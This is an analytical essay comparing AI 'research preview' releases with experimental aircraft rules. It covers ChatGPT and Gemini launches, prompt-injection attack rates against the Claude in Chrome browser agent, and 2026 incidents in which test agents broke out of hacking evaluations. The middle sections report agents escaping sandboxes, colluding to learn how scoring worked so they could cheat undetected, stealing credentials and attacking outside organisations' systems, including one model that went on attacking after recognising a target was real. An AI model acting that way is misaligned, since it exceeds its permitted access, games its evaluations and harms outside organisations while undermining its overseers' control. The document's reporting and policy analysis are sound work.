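| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026, "limited preview" | Partners whose names OpenAI gave the US government | — | About 20 companies | System card | General release after 13 days |
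| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026, limited release | Cyber defenders that Google had vetted | — | — | — | General release after 13 days |

The label "research preview" is a poor guide to how many people are involved. Companies have used it for both a chatbot with about 100 million users and a browser tool that began with 1,000.

### ChatGPT, from preview to product

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and asked users to report bad answers, as well as cases where its content filter blocked something harmless or let something harmful through. It was especially interested in harmful answers that users got without trying to provoke them. Adults could enter a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. The feedback addressed a real, if broad, research question, but OpenAI announced neither a maximum number of users nor an end date.

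Other companies with similar chatbots were more cautious. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the time that DeepMind had decided not to release its chatbot, Sparrow, for safety reasons, and that Google was letting people try its LaMDA model only in a test environment.

ChatGPT had a million users within five days, according to Sam Altman. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, about two months after launch. TikTok had taken nine months to reach that number, and Instagram about two and a half years. By March, 14% of American adults had tried ChatGPT.

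OpenAI showed new ChatGPT users a notice that called the system a "free research preview" and warned that it might produce false, offensive or biased text. OpenAI also asked them not to share sensitive information, because its trainers might read their conversations. An ethics board would expect researchers to tell participants most of this before a study. But the notice did not reach people who encountered ChatGPT's output without using it, such as a teacher marking an essay it had written.

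In February 2023 OpenAI began selling a subscription, ChatGPT Plus, for $20 a month. The free version kept its "research preview" label for months afterwards, so ChatGPT did not change from research to a product on any clear date.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025, announcing that it beat rival models on standard tests by "meaningful margins", but published no model card. When Nolan and Kahn (2025) asked why the card was missing, for *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

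The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental. According to TIME, Doshi said Google uses experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. Google would publish a model card when the finished version launched. But it had already opened the model to hundreds of millions of people who use Gemini for free, writing on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

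Google published a short model card on 16 April, the day it began offering the model under the name "Preview". PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, describes the two versions as essentially the same in its timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager". Google told Fortune it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had gone back on its commitments.

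A fuller version followed on 28 April, 34 days after the release. In it, Google reported that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), this version had 17 pages, with eight on the most serious risks and half a page on testing by outsiders. In the May edition, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report, but only once the whole 2.5 series was generally available.

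By Google's account, the public had been safe from the worst risks all along, but for a month outsiders could not check this. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models might soon help people make biological weapons. If Gemini was better than those models, as Google's results suggested, it might have been more dangerous too.

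On 29 August, in an open letter published by PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The signatories, who included former defence secretary Des Browne, wrote that calling a public model "experimental" did "not absolve Google of its safety obligations". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, name its outside testers and give the dates of their tests.

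Google DeepMind answered that it was keeping its commitments. It told TIME that several outside groups had examined the model, including Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. But the institute received the model only after its release, so even a complete model card on release day couldn't have included the institute's findings.

Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. The passages of the Seoul commitments that PauseAI quotes require companies to assess risks before deployment and to explain what role, if any, outsiders play in the assessment, but they set no deadline for publishing. PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the first requirement. Its complaint about outside testers is stronger, because Google failed to answer direct questions about them in April. It is harder to argue that Google kept its 2023 White House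 pledge, which promised safety reports for major public releases more powerful than existing models. The terms that Nolan and Kahn quote make no exception for experiments.

Google could have published late without the "experimental" label, however, as OpenAI did. In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research for ChatGPT subscribers without calling it a research preview, and its safety report also came 22 days late. OpenAI later published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Companies gave several reasons for missing documents, including that a model was "experimental", and their promises to publish were all voluntary.

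The law has since changed. If a developer covered by California's SB 53 released a model to hundreds of millions of people, it would struggle to delay its report by calling the release experimental, because it could hardly claim that the main purpose was to evaluate the model.

Google's practice has changed too. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups were still worried about Google's new way of releasing models in September 2025. In November, Google published *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which included more about the model's training data and intended uses than earlier cards had. Google's separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the same month, covered severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) then named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside testers of Gemini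 3.

Google reversed its 2025 approach with Gemini 4 Argon and started with a small group. It withheld the model from the public on 30 September 2026, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). The first users were cyber defenders whom Google had vetted. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that they could use the model without the normal guardrails. Google planned to admit AI Ultra subscribers once it was satisfied the model was robust enough, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026).

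General access came on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) wrote about the company's safety work on the model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing for weapons risks, hacking and manipulation, which is much closer to what the parliamentarians wanted.

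### Measuring attacks on a browser agent

Anthropic has published more measurements for its browser extension than exist for any other preview in the table. It opened the pilot on 26 August 2025 to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, which then cost $100 to $200 a month, according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. The main danger was prompt injection, which means hijacking an agent with hidden instructions.

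Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports the first results. Before the company added defences, 23.6% of its 123 test attacks succeeded. In one, Claude deleted a user's emails without asking. The new defences stopped that attack and cut the overall success rate to 11.2%, which was the rate when the pilot began. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, they cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. In all these tests, Claude acted on its own, so pilot testers who left confirmations switched on had some extra protection. Anthropic also blocked Claude from certain kinds of site, including financial services.

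Anthropic therefore let 1,000 people use a tool knowing that about one in nine of its test attacks succeeded against it. Most web pages contain no attack, so that figure isn't the share of users who were harmed. Two days before Anthropic announced the pilot, the software developer Simon Willison had predicted that the whole idea of such an extension was "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build one safely. He did credit Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

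Anthropic has since changed its tests twice, so the figures below don't form a single trend.

| Test | Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 prepared attacks | Extension at launch | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5, new safeguards | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, harder attacks by professionals | Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
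| 2026, the same harder attacks | Opus 5, current safeguards | 3.8% | 0% |

The automated attacker in the November test had 100 tries in each test environment and combined methods that had worked before. Anthropic also used it to test the old and new safeguards on the same older model, Sonnet 4. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time with the launch safeguards and 2.0% with the improved ones. Anthropic then opened the extension to all Max subscribers, and in December to every paid plan, though it warned that even a 1% success rate was a "meaningful risk".

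The November result for Opus 4.5, 1.4%, looks much less reassuring next to the later 16.7%. By 2026 no attack in the original test succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, so the company retired the test and had professionals write harder attacks. The best safeguards of November 2025 barely helped Opus 4.5 against these. Some of the settings had also changed, but most of the difference probably comes from the harder attacks. A low score on a company's own test shows that it can stop the attacks it has thought of, and the pilot was meant to find attacks that Anthropic had not thought of.

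The current safeguards did far better on the harder test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attacks got past them with Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and that 0.3% did with Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. Because of these results, Anthropic released the extension fully and let Claude act without approval for each step. The safeguards are still essential. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that, in a test of 129 browser scenarios, the zero success rate for attacks on Opus 5 holds only inside Anthropic's own products with both layers of protection switched on. Without those layers, the rate was 3.7%.

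An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many times they try. VentureBeat reports that when an earlier model, Opus 4.6, controlled a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance, eight would have been enough to pass 78.6%, because 1 − (1 − 0.178)^8 is about 79%. The gap between eight and 200 suggests that some situations are easy to attack and others very hard, and users can't tell from an average rate which kind they are in.

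Outsiders have also found faults. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes research presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2026 that found faults in five AI browsing tools. In Claude in Chrome, a user's ordinary request for a summary of their inbox could lead to their email being leaked and their stored files being shared. Finding this did not require a large public preview. The US government's AI testing centre likewise worked with OpenAI in July 2025 to find and fix security faults in ChatGPT Agent, the successor to Operator.

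Anthropic adds new attacks to its training from automated attackers, hired testers and its monitoring of real use, but its published results don't separate the three, so it is hard to say what the 1,000 pilot users contributed. In November it wrote that human security researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, which suggests that a few dozen experts may have taught the company more than most of its subscribers did. The pilot would have been better evidence if Anthropic had reported how many attacks its users encountered and how many of those were new to the company.

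Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing the failures, because a company that reports nothing can look safer than one that reports its failures. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Browser Agent Faces 31.5% Hijack Rate Pre-Safeguards*, Anthropic disclosed in May 2026 that 31.5% of attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded before safeguards were switched on, and about 1% afterwards. OpenAI and Google had published less complete figures.

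### Harm to users

Researchers demonstrated most of the known faults in browser agents by attacking accounts they controlled. The clearest documented harm to users of a preview came from a software bug, not from the model's behavior. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after the bug let some users see the titles of strangers' conversations. OpenAI found that the bug might also have exposed payment details, such as names and the last four digits of bank cards, for 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

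Less than two weeks later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It cited the leak, the lack of age checks, and doubts about OpenAI's legal right to train on personal information. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added an age check and given people more control over their data. The free version was still labelled a "research preview", but this did not affect the regulator's decision.

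Companies have sometimes restricted a preview themselves. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine. In long conversations the chatbot insulted some users, and it told one journalist that it loved him. Within about ten days, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, then raised the limit as it gained confidence. This stopped the worst behaviour without shutting the service. Microsoft could act quickly because the failures were so strange that people posted them online. A chatbot that gave slightly wrong medical advice would have attracted much less attention.

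### Harm to bystanders

Bystanders appear far less often in the record. The best-known is Mark Walters, the radio host whose defamation case against OpenAI failed.

ChatGPT's training data included information about people who had never used it. Italy's data protection regulator required OpenAI to let non-users, as well as users, object to such use of their data. Browser agents also expose people who email a tester, because the tester can agree to let Claude read the inbox without the senders' consent. If an attacker makes the agent forward those emails, the senders lose their privacy along with the tester.

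Such harm may be rare, but bystanders would also find it hard to notice. Someone whose private email leaked from a friend's account may never learn of the leak, let alone that an AI agent was involved. The feedback systems that companies built for previews collect complaints from users, who know which product gave them a bad answer and can report it by clicking a button.

The known incidents can't be turned into a rate either, because companies seldom publish how many tasks their agents complete during a preview or how many complaints they receive. One leaked inbox would be alarming among 1,000 pilot users but a very good record among 100 million. Most of the measurements that do exist come from the companies themselves. Nobody has released the same product to similar groups with and without the "research preview" label, so there is no direct evidence that the label makes people more careful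 or companies less careful.

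## When AI tests harm outsiders before any release

The best-documented harm to bystanders came from tests inside AI companies, not from previews. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left a test of their hacking skills and broken into other organisations' computers. Legal exemptions for testing before release rest on the assumption that an unreleased product can hurt only the people who work on it. That is reasonable for a chatbot that only shows text to engineers, but not for an agent that can search outsiders' computers for weaknesses.

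### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see how capable the models were. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left the test environment and, starting on 11 July, broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website.

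OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, also took part. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's first disclosure (2026), which it later updated, adds that the agents used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. The agents also took control of some of OpenAI's research computers, though OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

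Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and said so publicly the next day. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was among those who asked for far more detail. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August.

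The report showed that OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents. In early July, heavy activity by agents crashed an internal service. Security staff repaired it and let the hacking tests resume, but the people in charge of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it should have acted sooner on some of these signs.

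Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had first thought the agents were trying to get the test's answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat without being caught. Many had been given impossible tasks. They already had a way to produce the right answers but expected the scoring software to check how they had got them. The software did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

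Many agents wrote in their working notes that the attack went beyond their task, and then joined it anyway. Others refused.

The investigators were only partly independent. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information, though METR reported that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some decisions about the text. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the team was not asked to judge the safeguards, the extent of the damage or OpenAI's repairs. The report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but the public still depends mostly on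 the companies involved for information about the harm to outsiders.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

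Four of the runs affected the same organisation. Claude took passwords and other credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, malicious software that Claude had put online ran on 15 outside computers, including one belonging to a security company. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a firm that helps run its tests.

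Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had found the three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had not searched, they might never have found out, and no regulator would have known to ask about the incidents.

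The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, kept attacking even after it had recognized in its reasoning that a system was real, while the newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic finds this hopeful but acknowledges that three isolated incidents prove little. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training.

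### Does the EU's exclusion cover these tests?

The EU AI Act's exclusion for research and testing before release was written for work that stays inside a company. Lawyers and legislators disagree about how the exclusion applies when that work affects people outside the company, and the answer depends on three points.

Anselm Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank cep, writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exclusion in Article 2(8) probably applies to the test, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. The duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. On this reading, OpenAI had no clear channel for reporting the attack to the EU's AI Office, and perhaps no duty to report it.

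Küsters's reading fits the internal research model well, because OpenAI never meant to release it. It doesn't fit GPT-5.6 Sol if the general release on 9 July included Europe, because the test would then have taken place two days after release. Greenblatt's team attributed only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI found that its agents had copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. For Anthropic's Claude models, the answer may depend on whether each was already on sale in Europe when it was tested.

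The European Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This reading would close the gap, but it stretches the meaning of "placing on the market". A company that gives its engineers a coding agent is at least using the agent for its business, while a company that tests a model to find out what it can do may not be using it for anything else.

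The exclusion doesn't cover real-world testing, so a regulator could argue that these tests became real-world testing and lost the exclusion once they reached the open internet, whatever the companies intended. Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes.

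Anthropic's tests fit this argument a little better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's test environment had an open connection to the internet from the start. But both companies could reply that reaching outsiders by accident doesn't meet the Act's definition of a real-world test. A regulator that won this point would only have shown that the exclusion doesn't apply. It would still need to find a duty the company had broken, and the Act's conditions for real-world tests don't apply to general-purpose models.

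The regulator's most promising route seems to be the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which may apply before release because it covers a model's whole life. The Commission counts that life from the first large training run. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

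This argument fits the ordinary definitions when the model is on the European market. For the internal research model, the Commission would have to show that the duties applied even though nobody planned to sell it. If that model came from the same large training run as one already on sale, the Commission might try to treat it as a version of the model on sale, but OpenAI describes it only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

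Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission should explain its reading as soon as possible, and that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He would want the law updated if the exclusion turned out to be as broad as Küsters fears. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, thinks the Act is already inadequate for the most advanced models, especially on cybersecurity.

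### What the European Commission has done so far

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before it could enforce the rules. By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world. MLex reported at that time that OpenAI's models had targeted a German website in another incident.

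On 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models, but she did not name the recipients. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the AI Office had found the documents they had already volunteered insufficient.

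Both companies have replied. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Its unnamed sources, who were officials or others close to the matter, described a plan, not a decision. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. As of 6 December, it had announced no proceedings, found no breach and imposed no fines.

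If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information or answering misleadingly can bring a fine "on its own". That gives the Commission some power over both companies even while the meaning of Article 2(8) is unsettled. But the known July disclosures all concerned conduct before 2 August, when the fines became available, and the companies could argue that the Commission can't punish that conduct retrospectively.

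### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI on 16 November under two laws that were not written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares.

Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models in a flawed environment without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, of ignoring signs that agents had already got out, and of deceiving the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

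OpenAI's own report helps Bonta show that the harm was foreseeable. Before May, the company could say that nobody had expected its agents to cooperate and leave a test environment the company had checked. That is harder to say after the outage in early July, even though the agents later found new weaknesses. Courts don't usually require a defendant to have predicted every step that led to the harm, as long as the general kind of harm was predictable.

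The public nuisance claim may be harder because the known victims were a handful of organisations and some of their customers, not a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure and the wider public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court would then have to decide how much weight to give harm that has not happened yet.

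OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. These are good reasons to think OpenAI took the attack seriously afterwards, but they don't show whether it took enough care beforehand. The court has not ruled on any of this.

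OpenAI could convince EU regulators that a test is exempt from their safety law and still lose a lawsuit in San Francisco over harm the test caused. An exemption from a safety law removes the duties in that law, but it doesn't permit anyone to injure others. Similarly, restaurant hygiene rules don't apply to a home cook, but a neighbour who gets food poisoning at dinner may still be able to sue.

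Liability also has weaknesses as a way to control testing. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If the court found that each defendant committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state also wants court-ordered changes and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter much more.

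A lawsuit also needs evidence, and outsiders may not have any. Two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a complaint from Bonta's office that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A company that investigates itself and publishes the results, as both companies did, may give its opponents their best evidence, so if disclosure remains voluntary, the next company may disclose less.

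### Keeping dangerous tests possible

Banning these tests would be a poor response. Anthropic argues that safety testing of a model comes before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. A company that didn't test a model for hacking skills would learn about them only after release, when customers or criminals discovered them.

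The companies also have a reason to switch off safeguards during a test, since leaving them on might hide what a model could do for someone who got around them. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to attack the testing infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, so a test under those conditions would have been much safer.

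Monitoring can raise an alarm without changing what the model is told or allowed to try, so it doesn't create the same conflict. OpenAI had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this attack.

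Küsters doubts that such monitoring can work at scale, because even a small rate of false alarms could overwhelm staff who oversee millions of runs. Judging by Anthropic's figures, the problem seems manageable for hacking tests. If a monitor caught all six bad runs and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the rest, it would raise about 147 alarms, few enough for people to check. OpenAI's case should have been easier still, since about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents it launched were sending messages they weren't supposed to.

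A containment duty could therefore require companies to check before each test that the environment is closed, monitor the test while it runs, and give someone the power to stop it. The duty would also have to cover contractors such as Irregular. OpenAI has already adopted some of this under its own rules, which it can change. It now requires monitoring for tests of models that can use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says that its wider response has caused significant cost and delay, but by late August some of its research was resuming under the new controls.

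Reporting duties would interfere with research even less, as long as they depended on who was affected and not on whether the model had been released. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would instead require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill names the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, yet an attack that began in a structured test might go unreported.

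Küsters wants the Commission to explain how companies should report serious incidents that occur before release, and suggests aviation as a model, because independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log every case of serious misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the worst, ideally with outside researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. Neither proposal would stop a company from testing a dangerous model. Organisations like the two that Anthropic contacted would also need to be told quickly, because they can't change a stolen password until they know it has been stolen.

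## Experimental aircraft: permission to fly with limits

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses experimental airworthiness certificates to let people fly aircraft that nobody has yet shown to be safe. The certificate exempts an aircraft from the usual rule that it must match a design the FAA has approved, mainly on the condition that the operator stays away from crowds and doesn't carry paying passengers.

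The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025), the rule known as MOSAIC, explains that certification requirements become stricter as a kind of flying exposes the public to more risk. The FAA's *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View* (2025) rates that exposure as "very low" to "low" for experimental aircraft and "low" to "medium" for small aircraft of an approved design. Experimental aircraft are rated lower because the FAA restricts what their owners can do with them, so fewer people are exposed. The ratings don't mean that a prototype is less likely to crash than an ordinary light aircraft.

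### From application to test flight

A company that has built the first prototype of an electric air taxi can apply for an experimental certificate for research and development, which covers tests of new designs, equipment, techniques and uses. *Subpart H—Airworthiness Certificates* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rules, lists other purposes, including crew training, air racing, market surveys and flying home-built aircraft. MOSAIC added purposes for former military aircraft.

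The company must state the purpose of the experiment, how many flights or how much time it needs, and where it will fly. It must also supply drawings or photographs of the aircraft from three angles. The FAA can inspect the aircraft and ask for any other information it needs to protect the public.

The International Court of Justice asked similar questions about Japan's whaling, but here the company has to answer them before it starts. The company also has little reason to disguise a commercial purpose as research, because market surveys and sales demonstrations have their own experimental certificate. To get that certificate, a manufacturer must normally have flown a new aircraft for at least 50 hours and set up an inspection and maintenance programme.

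The prototype's first flights must take place over open water or sparsely populated land with light air traffic, according to eCFR's *Flight test areas*. The FAA assigns the area, and the company must keep the aircraft there until it has shown that the aircraft is controllable at all its normal speeds and in every manoeuvre it will perform, and has no hazardous features.

Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates*, a flight-training company's copy of the operating rules, lists further limits. The pilot must tell everyone aboard that the aircraft is experimental, as well as air traffic controllers when using their services. Flights must be by day and in conditions clear enough to navigate by sight, unless the FAA authorises otherwise. The FAA can also set limits for a particular aircraft, including on who may be aboard. EAA's *New Inspection Privileges for Amateur-Built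 Aircraft May Require New Operating Limitations* (2025) notes that these limits have the force of regulation.

A crash in California in February 2022 showed the value of a test area. A propeller blade broke off Joby's prototype air taxi during a high-speed test. Nobody was hurt, because the aircraft had no one aboard and came down in an uninhabited area.

Even after leaving its test area, an experimental aircraft may not fly over a densely populated area or in a congested airway without special permission. The FAA could previously give this permission for take-offs and landings. Since July 2026, it has been able to let certain aircraft fly over such areas in every phase of flight, according to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*.

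The FAA has never said how many residents make an area "densely populated". When asked about this and similar terms, FAA lawyers replied that they were "unable to provide you with discrete definitions". EAA's *Are homebuilt aircraft allowed to operate over densely populated areas?* describes a more practical condition that applies to many owners of home-built aircraft. They may cross a city if they fly high enough to land without endangering anyone below if the engine fails.

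### Carrying passengers for money

The company can't use its prototype as an air taxi, because the rules forbid experimental aircraft from carrying people or goods for payment in operations that need an airline or commercial operator's certificate. The FAA (2024) set out limited exceptions for paid flight training, and MOSAIC added another for aircraft that are part of a space launch system.

An experimental certificate for research lasts up to three years. Before MOSAIC the limit was one year, according to the old text reproduced in Chan Robles' *14 C.F.R. Subpart H—Airworthiness Certificates*. The company can renew the certificate, so the research can continue after a review at the expiry date.

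When the design is ready, the company applies for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. It can get another experimental certificate for the flights that show whether the aircraft meets the safety standards. Each aircraft also needs a standard airworthiness certificate, which requires it to match the approved design and be in a condition to fly safely. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that a company generally needs both approvals to provide air carrier services. Joby and its competitor Archer are taking this route because they plan to carry paying passengers, according to Aero Corner's *The FAA’s MOSAIC Rules Take Effect, Opening a Light-Sport Path for Personal eVTOLs*.

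An aircraft maker can't turn a research prototype into an airliner by putting it on sale, whereas OpenAI could sell a subscription to ChatGPT while the free version remained a "research preview". But the aviation system is slow. Holland & Knight call certification perhaps the most time-consuming part of bringing a new aircraft into use, and a bill in Congress is intended to improve the process for designs that existing standards don't cover.

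### Home-built aircraft that stay experimental

The time limit doesn't apply to amateur-built aircraft. An aircraft qualifies if people built the major portion of it solely for their own education or recreation. After an initial period of test flights, often 25 or 40 hours, the owner can fly it for decades under the same experimental label and take friends along without charging them.

In 2012 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published a study of amateur-built aircraft. It compared ten years of their accidents with those of similar factory-built aircraft, investigated every amateur-built accident in 2011, and drew on an Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA) survey of owners and builders. Amateur-built aircraft made up nearly 10% of the general aviation fleet, which consists mostly of private and training aircraft. In 2011 they accounted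 for about 15% of its accidents and 21% of its fatal accidents.

Engine failure and loss of control in flight were the most common problems. Many accidents happened early in an aircraft's life, when its builder was still discovering its faults. Many others happened soon after someone bought the aircraft used. Of the 224 accidents in 2011, 14 occurred on a new owner's first flight, and more than half involved aircraft the owner had bought used.

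Building an aircraft teaches the builder how it works, but the certificate passes to the next owner with the aircraft. A buyer can therefore rely on an exemption meant for the builder's education without learning what the builder learned. The buyer still learns about the aircraft by flying it, but is no longer restricted to the test area that protected other people during its first flights.

Builders normally had to fly alone during the test period, which put only one person at risk but left an inexperienced pilot without help. In 2014 the FAA began to let many of them bring a qualified second pilot, putting another person at risk on each flight in the hope of making a crash less likely.

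The accident shares in the NTSB study don't measure the risk per hour of flying in a home-built aircraft. If home-built aircraft were 10% of the fleet and had 21% of the fatal accidents, they had about 2.4 times as many fatal accidents per aircraft as the rest of the fleet. Their risk per hour would be about 2.4 times as high if they flew 10% of the hours, about five times as high if they flew 5%, and about 1.5 times as high if they flew 15%. A fall in the number of crashes is also hard to interpret, since owners may have flown less.

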